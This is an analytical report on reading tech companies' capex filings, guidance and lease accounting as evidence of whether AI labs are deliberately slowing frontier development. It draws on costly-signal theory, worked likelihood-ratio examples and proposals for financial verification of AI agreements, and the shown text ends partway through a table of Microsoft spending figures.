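# Capital Expenditure Disclosures and Earnings Guidance as Public Signals of AI Restraint

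## What company filings reveal about AI spending

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence, and many that sell them computing power, are public companies in the United States and must regularly publish what they earn, spend and owe. These accounts are one of the few public records of how fast the industry is growing, and they might let an outsider check a company's claim that it has chosen to slow down. The four biggest US spenders (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet) together expect to spend $720–740 billion on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026).

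On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his argument that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used the time for safety work. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised that the company would pace its training and deployment for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

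In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi interprets the company's listing documents to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI systems to improve their own successors. That worry is why it matters whether rivals can see restraint, meaning a company's deliberate choice to develop frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) more slowly than it could. A company that holds back alone loses customers to its rivals, and somebody else may build the dangerous system at about the same time anyway. If rivals can see that a company is holding back, they have less reason to hurry, and some might hold back as well.

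AI restraint is hard to observe because a data center looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company can announce that it has slowed, but a false announcement is easy to make. Financial reports are stronger evidence. According to *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), US law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in company reports, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must both certify the figures. A spending cut may also be a costly signal, meaning one that would be too expensive to fake for a company that didn't intend to slow down. But the officers certify only the amount spent, and readers usually have to infer the motive.

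### Three things "slowing" can mean

Pausing a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model, is the most direct way to slow down and the least likely to show up in a company's accounts. The company keeps its chips and keeps paying for them. Engineers can move the idle machines to other work within the same quarter, and there is currently plenty of it. Anthropic treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and reports more customer demand than it can serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If it stopped a run tomorrow, customers would probably use the freed capacity and the quarterly computing bill would look much the same.

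A company can also let its total computing power grow more slowly by buying or renting fewer new chips than it could. Its accounts show this only in dollars, and higher prices can raise spending without adding computing power. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of a planned $190 billion budget for 2026, or about 13%, to higher prices for memory chips and components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Total computing power also covers much more than frontier training, which is the computing work, including experiments, that produces a company's most capable new models. A company could cut back what it offers to customers and leave its training unchanged.

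A cut in data center construction is the easiest kind of AI slowdown to find in company accounts, because construction is expensive and companies commit to it years ahead. That lead time also makes it a poor measure of current activity. A company that abandons a site today will have less room for chips some years from now, but its existing data centers will keep running. Alphabet, unlike most companies, breaks down its spending on technical infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers, so outsiders can tell a cut in chips from a cut in buildings.

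Capital spending and AI training can move in opposite directions. A company might suspend its largest training run in the same month that it signs a record order for chips. Lower spending also may not reflect a decision to slow down. When Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October, the explanation, according to Fitzgerald, was that outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

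### From the lab to the chip maker

Much of the money passes through several companies. An AI lab is a company that trains frontier models, whether or not it owns the data centers it uses. A lab that owns none might rent computing power from a hyperscaler, a company that owns and rents out computing at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Oracle. (Analysts also count Meta as a hyperscaler, though it builds mainly for itself.) The hyperscaler might in turn lease a building from a specialist data-center landlord and fill it with processors from a chip maker such as Nvidia.

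A lab's decision to rent computing capacity now appears in four companies' accounts. The lab records a running cost, the hyperscaler records a purchase of chips and a lease, the data center landlord records construction and then rent, and the chip maker records a sale. Adding these together would count the same machines several times. Changes at the lab are also harder to see in the other companies' accounts. If the lab gives up its capacity and another customer takes it the next day, the hyperscaler's accounts barely change.

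Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes. Some of the suppliers are also shareholders. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

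Companies also switch between renting and owning data centers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic now plans data centers of its own. Meta, which mostly owns what it uses, has moved partway toward renting. It has taken a 20% share in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald, who has followed these numbers for years, does not know whether Meta's 20% will appear in its reported capital spending or elsewhere on the balance sheet, so a rival may well misread Meta's filings.

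### Capex, guidance and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Companies define it differently, and some include finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. Capex excludes ordinary rent under an operating lease. The difference in definitions shows up even in headline figures. For the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald puts Amazon's capex at $78.7 billion, including finance leases, while Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times figure of $75.8 billion.

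Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own spending or results. Alphabet's guidance for 2026 capex is $195–205 billion. It had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implies spending of $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51.4 billion in the third. Guidance can therefore show readers that spending is set to accelerate before the increase appears in the accounts, provided the forecast is honest and suppliers deliver.

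Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its operations minus its cash capex. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, because operations brought in roughly $42 billion and capex was higher than that. A company in that position has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings to keep building. It may then cut capex because money is tight, and from outside that cut would look much like restraint.

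### The documents

A rival would find these numbers in five places.

| Document | What it contains | When it appears | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | Shortened financial statements, management's discussion of results, risk factors | After each of the first three fiscal quarters; within 40 days for the largest companies | No |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Full financial statements with notes, description of the business and its properties, management's discussion, material contracts as exhibits | Once a year; within 60 days for the largest companies | Yes (the financial statements) |
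| Event report (Form 8-K) | News of a single event, such as a major contract, a large write-down or the quarterly earnings release | Usually within four business days of the event | No |
| Listing prospectus (part of Form S-1) | Business, risks and finances of a company about to sell shares to the public | Before the first sale, with amendments | Yes for the annual statements |
| Earnings call | Executives' remarks on the results, forecasts, answers to analysts | Normally every quarter, soon after the earnings release | No |

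The annual report is the most dependable of these and the slowest. An independent accountant has audited its financial statements, and the notes cover obligations that capex leaves out. Management must also discuss known trends or uncertainties that could materially affect results, so if a large company slowed its AI work enough to change its prospects, it would probably have to say so there. FINRA's *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities* notes that companies file a 10-Q only for the first three quarters, so readers have to calculate fourth-quarter figures by subtracting those quarters from the annual total.

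The event report, Form 8-K, is much quicker, and about as fast as compulsory disclosure gets, but it omits some deals. Companies must report material agreements only if they fall outside the ordinary course of business. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* gives the example of a retailer with a chain of stores, which need not report the lease on one more. A hyperscaler signing for its next data center may be in a similar position, so the lack of a report does not prove that no deal took place. The form also covers the early termination of a material agreement, so a company that cancelled a very large chip or data-center contract might have to disclose it within the week.

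A company typically files an S-1 to register its first public sale of shares, according to the SEC's *Investing in an IPO*. The prospectus inside it must include audited annual financial statements, but the company may black out commercially sensitive terms in the contracts it attaches, according to Free Writings & Perspectives' *What's the Deal?* (2022). Anthropic's filing appeared on 26 October 2026 and ran to 335 pages. It gave the public a detailed view of a frontier lab's finances, and the company's later quarterly and annual reports will show how those finances change.

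Executives commonly explain their guidance on earnings calls, where analysts can press them on it. On the October calls, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more in 2027", and Alphabet again forecast a significant increase. Auditors do not check forecasts, and companies can revise them three months later.

Company filings may not show a cut in AI spending until months after it happens. If a large company whose financial year follows the calendar cuts its chip orders on 1 January, its first quarterly report after the cut is due around 10 May, based on the 40-day limit given in SEC Filing Data's *10-Q vs 10-K*. Even that report may show little if older orders are still arriving. The SEC has proposed letting companies choose between quarterly and twice-yearly reports. For a company that chose twice-yearly reports, the same limit would move the date to about 9 August. *SEC's quarterly reporting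 retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute have all objected that the change would widen information gaps. *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), by four accounting scholars, argues that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. The change was still a proposal in late November 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects final rules from the SEC's wider disclosure program in early 2027.

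### Companies that file nothing comparable

All of this applies to companies that have sold shares to the public or are about to. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, has not yet sold shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports that the company submitted listing papers to the SEC confidentially in June 2026, so outsiders cannot read them. OpenAI then postponed the listing, and its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company would probably be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026).

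Until then, OpenAI can study Anthropic's accounts but not the other way around. The nearest substitute is the accounts of OpenAI's suppliers, which combine its orders with those of other customers. Those totals might reveal a collapse in OpenAI's demand for computing power but would not reveal a modest slowdown.

Many Chinese developers are even harder to track through SEC filings. A private company with no US listing doesn't have to file with the SEC, and foreign companies that trade in the United States usually submit their annual reports on different forms from American companies. A US lab that wanted to know whether its Chinese competitors had slowed would have to look mostly outside the SEC's database.

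## When a spending cut is evidence of restraint

Companies usually don't state the motive for a spending cut in their accounts, so a rival has to judge how much it can infer from the cut itself. A cut is evidence of restraint only if a company deliberately holding back would be more likely to make it than a company that isn't.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it falsely, and a blog post announcing a slowdown is close to cheap talk. The theory of costly signals explains when an action is more believable than such a post.

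The economist Michael Spence gave the theory its standard form in 1973, using education as his example. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find studying easier, a degree can reveal ability even when the course taught nothing useful for the job. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes Spence's later definition, in which the signal has a cost that "varies with product quality". An act that is equally expensive and equally worthwhile for everyone reveals nothing about the person performing it, even if it is very expensive.

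In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) applied this to governments trying to convince one another and distinguished two ways they can do so. A government can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilizing troops. Or it can tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it only if it backs down later, such as making a public promise that voters at home would be angry to see broken.

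Quek noticed that sunk costs and tied-hands costs differ in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on what it does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms. A sender incurs sunk costs immediately, and tied-hands costs later if it breaks its word. It incurs installment costs later whatever it does, as when a country commits itself to maintaining a military base abroad. It incurs reducible costs immediately but recovers some of them if it follows through. For example, a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters recovers some of their cost if it fights, because the shelters reduce its losses. Most real signals combine several of these mechanisms.

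In December 2017 Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war over territory and paid a cost of 0, 2 or 10 (on a scale from 0 to 10) to send the threat. They then rated how likely the country was to carry it out. For three of the mechanisms, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost, while a high cost did make it more believable. Reducible costs worked even when they were low. Members of the public judging a war threat differ greatly from analysts judging a budget, and the ratings show what people believed, not whether they were right. But if rivals react similarly, a token cancellation fee would not make a spending cut more believable. In an earlier and more discouraging experiment by Quek, players with strong resolve paid sunk costs more often, but their opponents were just as likely to back down without the signal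 as with it.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four mechanisms to AI. It classed public commitments to test models as tied hands, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers as installment costs. CSET also warned that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. Many spending cuts are probably unintentional signals, since a company that trims its budget to save money isn't trying to tell rivals anything. Such cuts can still be informative, and they have the advantage that the company didn't stage them.

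### Four ways to spend less

Lowering guidance is the closest of the four to cheap talk. The company pays no fee to lower its forecast and can raise it again three months later. Lowering it still commits the company slightly, because executives who keep missing their own forecasts lose investors' trust, and the share price may react on the day of the announcement.

Declining a lease is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, even though it costs the company more than it appears to. A competitor may take the building, and the company then has to wait for another. The business it loses while it waits is the closest thing to an installment cost. But the company also saves rent, and no filing lists the leases it decided against. A rival could see only that the total of signed leases had stopped growing.

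The fee for cancelling a chip order is a sunk cost, because the money is gone whether or not the company stays slow. Restrained companies and others would pay the same fee, so the evidence depends on how much the company wants the chips. A company fighting to stay at the frontier wants them badly and would hurt itself by cancelling, but one with too few customers might pay the fee to escape a larger bill. A cancellation is therefore much stronger evidence of restraint when the company has more demand than it can serve.

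Writing off a half-built site uses no cash, though it looks the most dramatic. The company spent the money earlier and now records that the site is worth less than it cost. The sacrifice is again the lost capacity, which the company can partly offset by selling the land or building elsewhere.

None of these is a reducible cost, the kind that worked best in Quek's experiments. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a possible version, in which the sender puts assets in escrow, recovers them if it keeps its commitment, and forfeits them if it doesn't. They write about governments, and by restraint they mean that a country with very powerful AI would choose not to threaten other countries' survival, but their main objection to costly signals also applies to companies. They argue that sunk and installment costs are poor evidence when the prize is overwhelming advantage,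 because an aggressive state would incur them too, so that others would leave it alone until it had won. A lab that expected to win the whole market might likewise pay a cancellation fee to make its rivals relax.

The parallel is imperfect, because a company that cancels an order has fewer chips afterward as well as less money. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes the feared behavior difficult or impossible later. A cancelled order is a weak and temporary version, since the company can order again but has to wait for delivery. A bluffer would need computing power from elsewhere, so a rival should check whether a cancellation at one supplier coincides with a new contract at another. Patell and Guest's other worry, that intentions and the people in charge change, is harder to deal with. It makes an honest signal in March weaker evidence of what the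 company will want in December.

### The test

A likelihood ratio puts these judgments on one scale. It is the probability of a particular disclosure if the company is restraining itself, divided by the probability of the same disclosure if it is not. A ratio of 1 means that the disclosure is worthless as evidence. The reader starts from a prior, the probability they gave to restraint before opening the filing, expresses it as odds, and multiplies:

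odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability if restrained ÷ probability if not restrained)

The numbers in the examples below are invented to show the method. The prior is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

Suppose a company cuts its capex and gives no reason. A restrained company might do this with probability 0.60, since some would slow their training without changing the budget. An unrestrained company might do it with probability 0.15. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds of restraint from 1:19 to 4:19, or a probability of about 17%. The cut is evidence of restraint, but restraint remains unlikely.

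Now suppose the company cancels a large order, pays the penalty and states in a filing that it did so to slow its frontier training. Most restrained companies would not go that far, so the probability that one would is only 0.30. Hardly any other company would do it, so 0.01 seems fair for the rest. The likelihood ratio is then 30, the odds of restraint become 30 to 19, and the probability of restraint is about 61%. The stated reason is stronger evidence in a filing than in a blog post because lying in a filing is illegal.

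| Assumptions | Plain capex cut | Cancellation with penalty and stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| As above, 5% prior | 17% | 61% |
| Prior of 1% | 4% | 23% |
| Prior of 20% | 50% | 88% |
| 5% prior, disclosure twice as likely without restraint | 10% | 44% |

The cancellation result depends heavily on the 0.01. If the true figure were 0.05, the 61% would fall to 24%, and the event is so rare that past cases give almost no basis for choosing between 0.01 and 0.05. Reporting 61% without a range therefore overstates what is known.

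The absence of a cut is weaker evidence against restraint than a cut is for it. On the same numbers, 40% of restrained companies and 85% of the others would not cut capex. A reader who initially gave restraint a 50% chance should still give it about 32% after seeing no cut.

Ratios can be multiplied together only if the disclosures are independent. Cancelling an order itself lowers capex, so multiplying the ratio of 30 for the cancellation by the ratio of 4 for the capex cut, which gives a probability of 86%, counts one decision twice. The reader also has to decide beforehand which kind of slowing to look for. A ratio of 4 might be fair for a company that has chosen to add computing power more slowly. If a company has only paused one training run, its budget may hardly change, so the ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 5%.

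Innocent explanations account for the 0.15. Suppose weak demand and late deliveries from suppliers contribute 0.05 each, expensive borrowing 0.03, and accounting changes, such as Microsoft's, 0.02. A reader who could rule out the first two would be left with 0.05. The ratio would then be roughly 12, and the probability would rise from 17% to about 39% without any new statement from the company.

A capex cut can also become weaker evidence of restraint as people start to use it as a signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes judging a signal partly by its "fakeability", meaning how easy it is to send without taking the action it implies, and partly by how its meaning shifts under perverse incentives. If rivals and regulators began to reward low capex, companies could lower the figure by renting under operating leases, which capex excludes. More companies would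 then report cuts without showing any restraint.

### How far to trust the accounts

The best argument for relying on company accounts is that they are hard to falsify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, takes the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a model for having staff attest that their organization is not doing prohibited AI research. The Act requires executives to certify their company's financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false certifications. A large purchase also appears in the supplier's books, so a company that falsely claimed to have cancelled a $20 billion chip order would have to deceive its auditor and hope that nobody compared its figures with the chip maker's. Sums of that size are hard to hide under another heading, and public companies already publish them without any treaty or inspector.

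Company accounts measure spending, which can fall while training grows. Capex records what a company adds to its stock of machines, so a company that spends $100 billion one year and $80 billion the next may still own far more computing power than before. It can also devote a larger share of that power to training. Developing better methods may not take much money either. Scher cites research which found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a company pushing the frontier still needs big, more visible tests.

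The objection is the stronger argument about motive. An audit can convince a rival that a company cut its spending, but not that it did so out of restraint, because a cut made for lack of customers would pass the same audit.

### Financial intelligence in AI-verification proposals

Researchers who design checks for international AI agreements have also considered money as evidence, mostly for catching hidden projects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including financial intelligence, which is one of five that a government could use without the suspected country's consent. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and monitor payments to chip makers, and governments would compare the results with customs data. The precedent is the US system for reporting suspicious transactions. In the early 2010s,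 one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and to the seizure of more than $100 million. Wasil and colleagues note that buyers could evade such monitoring by using shell companies.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reason that covert AI projects are expensive enough to leave a substantial money trail. They rate tracking that trail as highly feasible and think governments could start doing it effectively in less than a year. But they assume political will on the scale of the US response to 9/11, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

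*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more positive about financial and procurement intelligence, which it rates as very well suited to finding developers who evade an agreement by spreading their training across many small sites. Illicitly developing a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost roughly $441 million under the limits of one proposed treaty. The paper suggests auditing organizations suspected of undisclosed purchases. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would use chip makers' and distributors' sales records to check the computing clusters that owners declare.

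Financial intelligence remains a minor part of this literature. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found it in only two, those by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. They also report that the research group Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. Even when a chip's owner and location are known, its use may not be.

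The verifiers in these proposals look for purchases that an agreement forbids, and a single suspicious payment may be enough to start an investigation. A rival reading public accounts is trying to establish that some training did not happen, which no single missing payment can show. Scher would use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring by organizations under suspicion. For organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, Scher prefers automated code reviews and monitoring of their models' activity.

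## Reading reported capital expenditure

A rival has to establish that a company cut its capex before asking why. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) lowered its capex forecast for the calendar year by $15 billion, to about $175 billion, but said its investment plans had not changed. Both statements can be true, because capex depends on what a company decides to count.

### One quarter at Amazon, three totals

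Amazon's capital expenditure for the third quarter of 2026 was reported as both $75.8 billion and $78.7 billion, probably because definitions differ. A third figure lies between the two.

| Figure | Definition it fits |
|---|---|
| $75.8 billion | Cash paid for property and equipment, minus cash received from property sales and incentives |
| $77.3 billion | Cash paid, with nothing subtracted |
| $78.7 billion | Cash paid, plus assets obtained under finance leases |

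Fitzgerald states the definition behind the highest figure. The definitions matched to the other two figures are inferences from Amazon's cash flow statement, which lists purchases on one line and proceeds from sales and incentives on the next. Amazon forecasts about $220 billion of "cash CapEx" for the year, so that measure, the lowest of the three, is the right one for checking its progress.

The highest and lowest measures differ by less than 4%, which hardly matters in a quarter when Amazon's spending more than doubled from a year earlier, but would matter to someone looking for a small cut. A reader who used the highest measure one quarter and the lowest the next would see a drop of that size even if spending hadn't changed. Subtracting proceeds can mislead by much more. If Amazon sold $10 billion of data centers to a landlord and rented them back, the lowest figure could drop by $10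 billion while the same machines kept running.

The other big spenders define capital expenditure differently. Alphabet's headline figure is cash paid, excluding finance leases. Meta adds the principal it repays on finance leases, so each lease enters its capex gradually. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins. A combined total such as $720–740 billion therefore mixes different measures. It can show that the industry is spending more, but not that one company slowed slightly more than another.

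### Cash paid and assets received

A company can receive a shipment of servers in June and pay for it in August. Microsoft would count the servers in June, whereas a company that reports cash capex would count them in August. For the June quarter of 2026, Microsoft reported capex of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases. That leaves about $35.4 billion of purchased assets, close to the $35.8 billion it paid in cash.

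Cash capital expenditure can differ from the value of the equipment a company receives in the same period. Epoch AI found that Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment grew by about $16 billion in the second half of 2025. Physical assets usually grow by less than capex because some purchases only replace worn-out machines. In that half-year, Microsoft's assets grew by about $3 billion more than Epoch AI's measure of capex, which leaves out unpaid bills. Without the increase in unpaid bills, they would have grown by $13 billion less than capex. A rival watching only cash spending would have learned of those deliveries late and might later have mistaken the payment of old bills for new expansion.

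Some spending on computing never enters capex. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $115.9 billion of cash spent on property and equipment. It also recorded a net outflow of $19.9 billion under "other" investing, compared with a small inflow the year before, and said the change was mainly money used to help purchase components. At the end of June, other parties owed it $27.8 billion in connection with such purchases, up from $8.2 billion. Microsoft is probably advancing money to the firms that build its servers. Neither its capex nor its free cash flow includes that outflow. Alphabet's capex similarly excludes the AI chips it makes to sell, which count as inventory, even if a frontier lab ends up training on them. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet executives saying that this inventory reduced free cash flow in the third quarter.

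### Servers, buildings and warehouses

A cut in construction takes years to limit computing power, so a rival also needs to know how capex is split between servers and buildings. In late 2025, Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that roughly half of Microsoft's quarterly capex went on processors and the other half on assets meant to last 15 years or more. By June 2026, about two thirds went on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

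The balance sheet shows the same shift. According to Epoch AI, servers and other computing equipment made up 57% of the growth in Microsoft's physical assets in the second half of 2025. Subtracting that half-year from the totals in Microsoft's annual report gives about 68% for the first half of 2026. Total growth fell only slightly, from $68 billion to $65 billion, so a reader who followed only the total would have missed the shift toward computing equipment.

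Microsoft's Amy Hood told analysts that processors have fairly short lead times, so the company can "just slow down" its purchases if demand changes. A company that chose restraint could do the same. If the server part of capex holds steady and only the building part falls, the cause is more likely to be construction or accounting than restraint.

Separating AI spending from other spending is harder. Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses and its delivery network. Fitzgerald puts third-quarter capex for AWS, the cloud division, at $51.1 billion. That is 65% of his total for Amazon, though his text gives the share as over 73%. By his growth rates, about two thirds of the increase in Amazon's capex since the previous quarter came from outside AWS. If those figures are right, Amazon's total could fall sharply next year because the company had finished a round of warehouse building. Even AWS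 spending covers ordinary cloud storage and databases as well as AI.

Microsoft's research and development expense is closer to frontier training than its capital expenditure is, because it includes the cost of AI training and depreciation on the machines its researchers use. That expense rose 9% in the year to June, to $35.6 billion, while cash spent on property and equipment rose 80%, so most of the new capacity probably serves customers. But the research and development expense also includes salaries, and it probably excludes training that OpenAI does on machines it rents from Microsoft, so it can't be used to measure frontier training either.

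### How Microsoft's forecast fell by $15 billion

From July 2026, Microsoft assumes that its data centers and offices will last 25 years, up from 15. The change spreads the cost of buildings it owns over more years and can affect whether leases on buildings it rents count as capex.

Under the US accounting standard for leases, ASC 842, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five conditions:

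- the tenant owns the asset at the end;
- the tenant has an option to buy it and is reasonably certain to do so;
- the lease lasts for the major part of the asset's remaining economic life;
- the payments, discounted to today's value, amount to substantially all of what the asset is worth;
- the asset is so specialized that the landlord would have no other use for it.

Otherwise it is an operating lease. The standard suggests 75% as a reasonable cut-off for "major part" and 90% for "substantially all", and many companies use them.

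The third condition links useful life to capex. It refers to economic life, which is how long anyone could profitably use the building, whereas useful life is how long this company expects to use it. In practice, the two estimates have to be roughly consistent. A company that depreciates its own data centers over 25 years could hardly persuade its auditor that a similar rented one has an economic life of only 15.

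At a 75% cut-off, a lease on a new building with a 15-year life counts as a finance lease if it runs for at least 11.25 years. If the building has a 25-year life, the lease must run for at least 18.75 years. Leases between those lengths can therefore change class. Many of Microsoft's leases probably fall in that range, since its existing finance leases had an average of 13 years left in June.

Suppose a company rents a new data center worth $1 billion for 15 years, at $75 million a year, paid at the end of each year. (The lease is invented, but the 4.5% discount rate is the average on Microsoft's finance leases.)

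| | Building life of 15 years | Building life of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lease term as a share of building life | 100% | 60% |
| Discounted rent as a share of building value | 81% | 81% |
| Class of lease | Finance | Operating |
| Added to capex when the lease begins | $805 million | Nothing |
| Total rent over 15 years | $1,125 million | $1,125 million |

The building, the rent and the chips inside are the same in both columns. But the longer life doesn't change every lease's classification. At a rent of $85 million a year, the discounted payments would be 91% of the building's value, and the lease would remain a finance lease under the fourth condition.

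The change lowers free cash flow slightly, even though it also lowers capex. Free cash flow counts all the rent on an operating lease, because rent comes out of cash from operations. On a finance lease it counts only the interest, because repayments of principal appear under financing. In the first year of the invented lease, $36 million of the $75 million payment would be interest and $39 million would be principal, so reclassifying the lease as an operating lease would lower free cash flow by $39 million. A real cut in spending would normally raise free cash flow, which gives a rival one way to tell a cut from a reclassification.

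Hood explained the mechanism on the call and said that, apart from this effect, the company's investment expectations for 2026 were unchanged. A Morningstar analyst quoted by CFO Dive did not consider the change controversial. BTW Media wrote that the expenditure "changes accounting bucket". Other reports were less reliable. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* described the forecast as unchanged at $175 billion, although it had been $190 billion. CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* attributed the drop to spreading leases over 25 years, but the leases did not get longer. A rival relying on news summaries could easily have misunderstood the change.

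The size of the adjustment also suggests that Microsoft was about to start leasing buildings faster than before, even though the forecast looked like a cut. The adjustment applies only to leases beginning from July, so the whole $15 billion relates to half a year. In the entire previous fiscal year, Microsoft obtained $24.6 billion of assets under finance leases.

Outsiders still depend on Microsoft's word for the split. If the company had quietly dropped $3 billion of projects in the same month and reclassified $12 billion of leases, the forecast would have looked the same. Outsiders can check the claim against the lease notes in the company's later reports, where reclassified leases should appear as new operating leases.

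The change also makes comparisons over time harder. Microsoft's capex for calendar 2026 will combine six months on the old basis with six on the new. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* gives capex of $45.2 billion for the September quarter, up 30% from $34.9 billion a year earlier. If half of the expected $15 billion belonged to that quarter, capex on the old basis would have been nearly $53 billion, an increase of about 51%. The late deliveries behind Microsoft's October forecast cut also affected that quarter, so the true adjustment may have been smaller. Year-on-year comparisons will remain distorted until the second half of 2027, when both periods being compared will be on the new basis.

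The proportion spent on servers will shift too. Before the change, Microsoft's forecast implied capex of about $117 billion for the second half of 2026. If two thirds of that was for short-lived assets, removing $15 billion of building leases would raise the short-lived share to about 76%, even though Microsoft bought and rented the same things.

### Why server lives matter less

Companies also revise how long they expect servers to last. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It expected the change to lower its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion. Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

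Neither change altered what the companies paid for servers. If a company buys $6 billion of servers, capex records $6 billion. Annual depreciation is $1.2 billion over five years, or $1 billion over six. The longer life raises reported profit in the early years but doesn't change cash or capex. A rival can ignore server lives when measuring how much a company spent, but not when using depreciation or profit to estimate how much equipment the company has.

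Rented servers are a partial exception, because the same lease conditions apply to them. A four-year lease covers 80% of a five-year life but only 73% of a 5.5-year life, so Meta's revision could in principle stop such a lease from counting as a finance lease. It would often still count as one, because four years of rent usually covers nearly all of a server's value.

### What auditors and accounting rules limit

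A company needs evidence for its estimate of an asset's useful life, and auditors review significant estimates, so it can't pick whichever one gives the capex figure it wants. But the range of defensible estimates is wide. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's statement that its data center assets have useful lives of seven to 40 years, and Microsoft's old and new figures both fall well within that range.

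A company applies a new estimate from the date of the change and doesn't restate earlier results. It classifies a lease when the lease begins and normally reconsiders only if the contract changes, or if it changes its mind about extending the lease or buying the asset. Microsoft therefore can't reclassify its existing finance leases, a liability of $66.6 billion in June, as operating leases just because it now expects buildings to last longer. The new estimate can affect the classification of new leases only, and US companies have to disclose in their notes the value of the lease assets they obtained under each class.

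Audits come late, however. The accounting firm Deloitte signed its audit of Microsoft's accounts on 29 July 2026, the day of the earnings call, but those accounts end on 30 June and still list building lives of five to 15 years. The first audited annual accounts on the new basis are due in mid-2027. Deloitte singled out revenue and uncertain tax positions as especially difficult to audit, but not useful lives. Its opinion also covers the cash flow statement and the notes, which don't list Microsoft's headline capex figure separately. They do list the cash spent on property and equipment, which leaves the least room for judgment of all the figures discussed here.

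### Checking whether spending really fell

The first step is to rebuild several years on one definition, using the notes as well as the headline figure. For a company that can move leases between classes, a sensible choice is cash paid plus all new leases. Microsoft's figures for fiscal years ending in June are:

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid for property and equipment | 44.5 | 64.6 | 115.9 |
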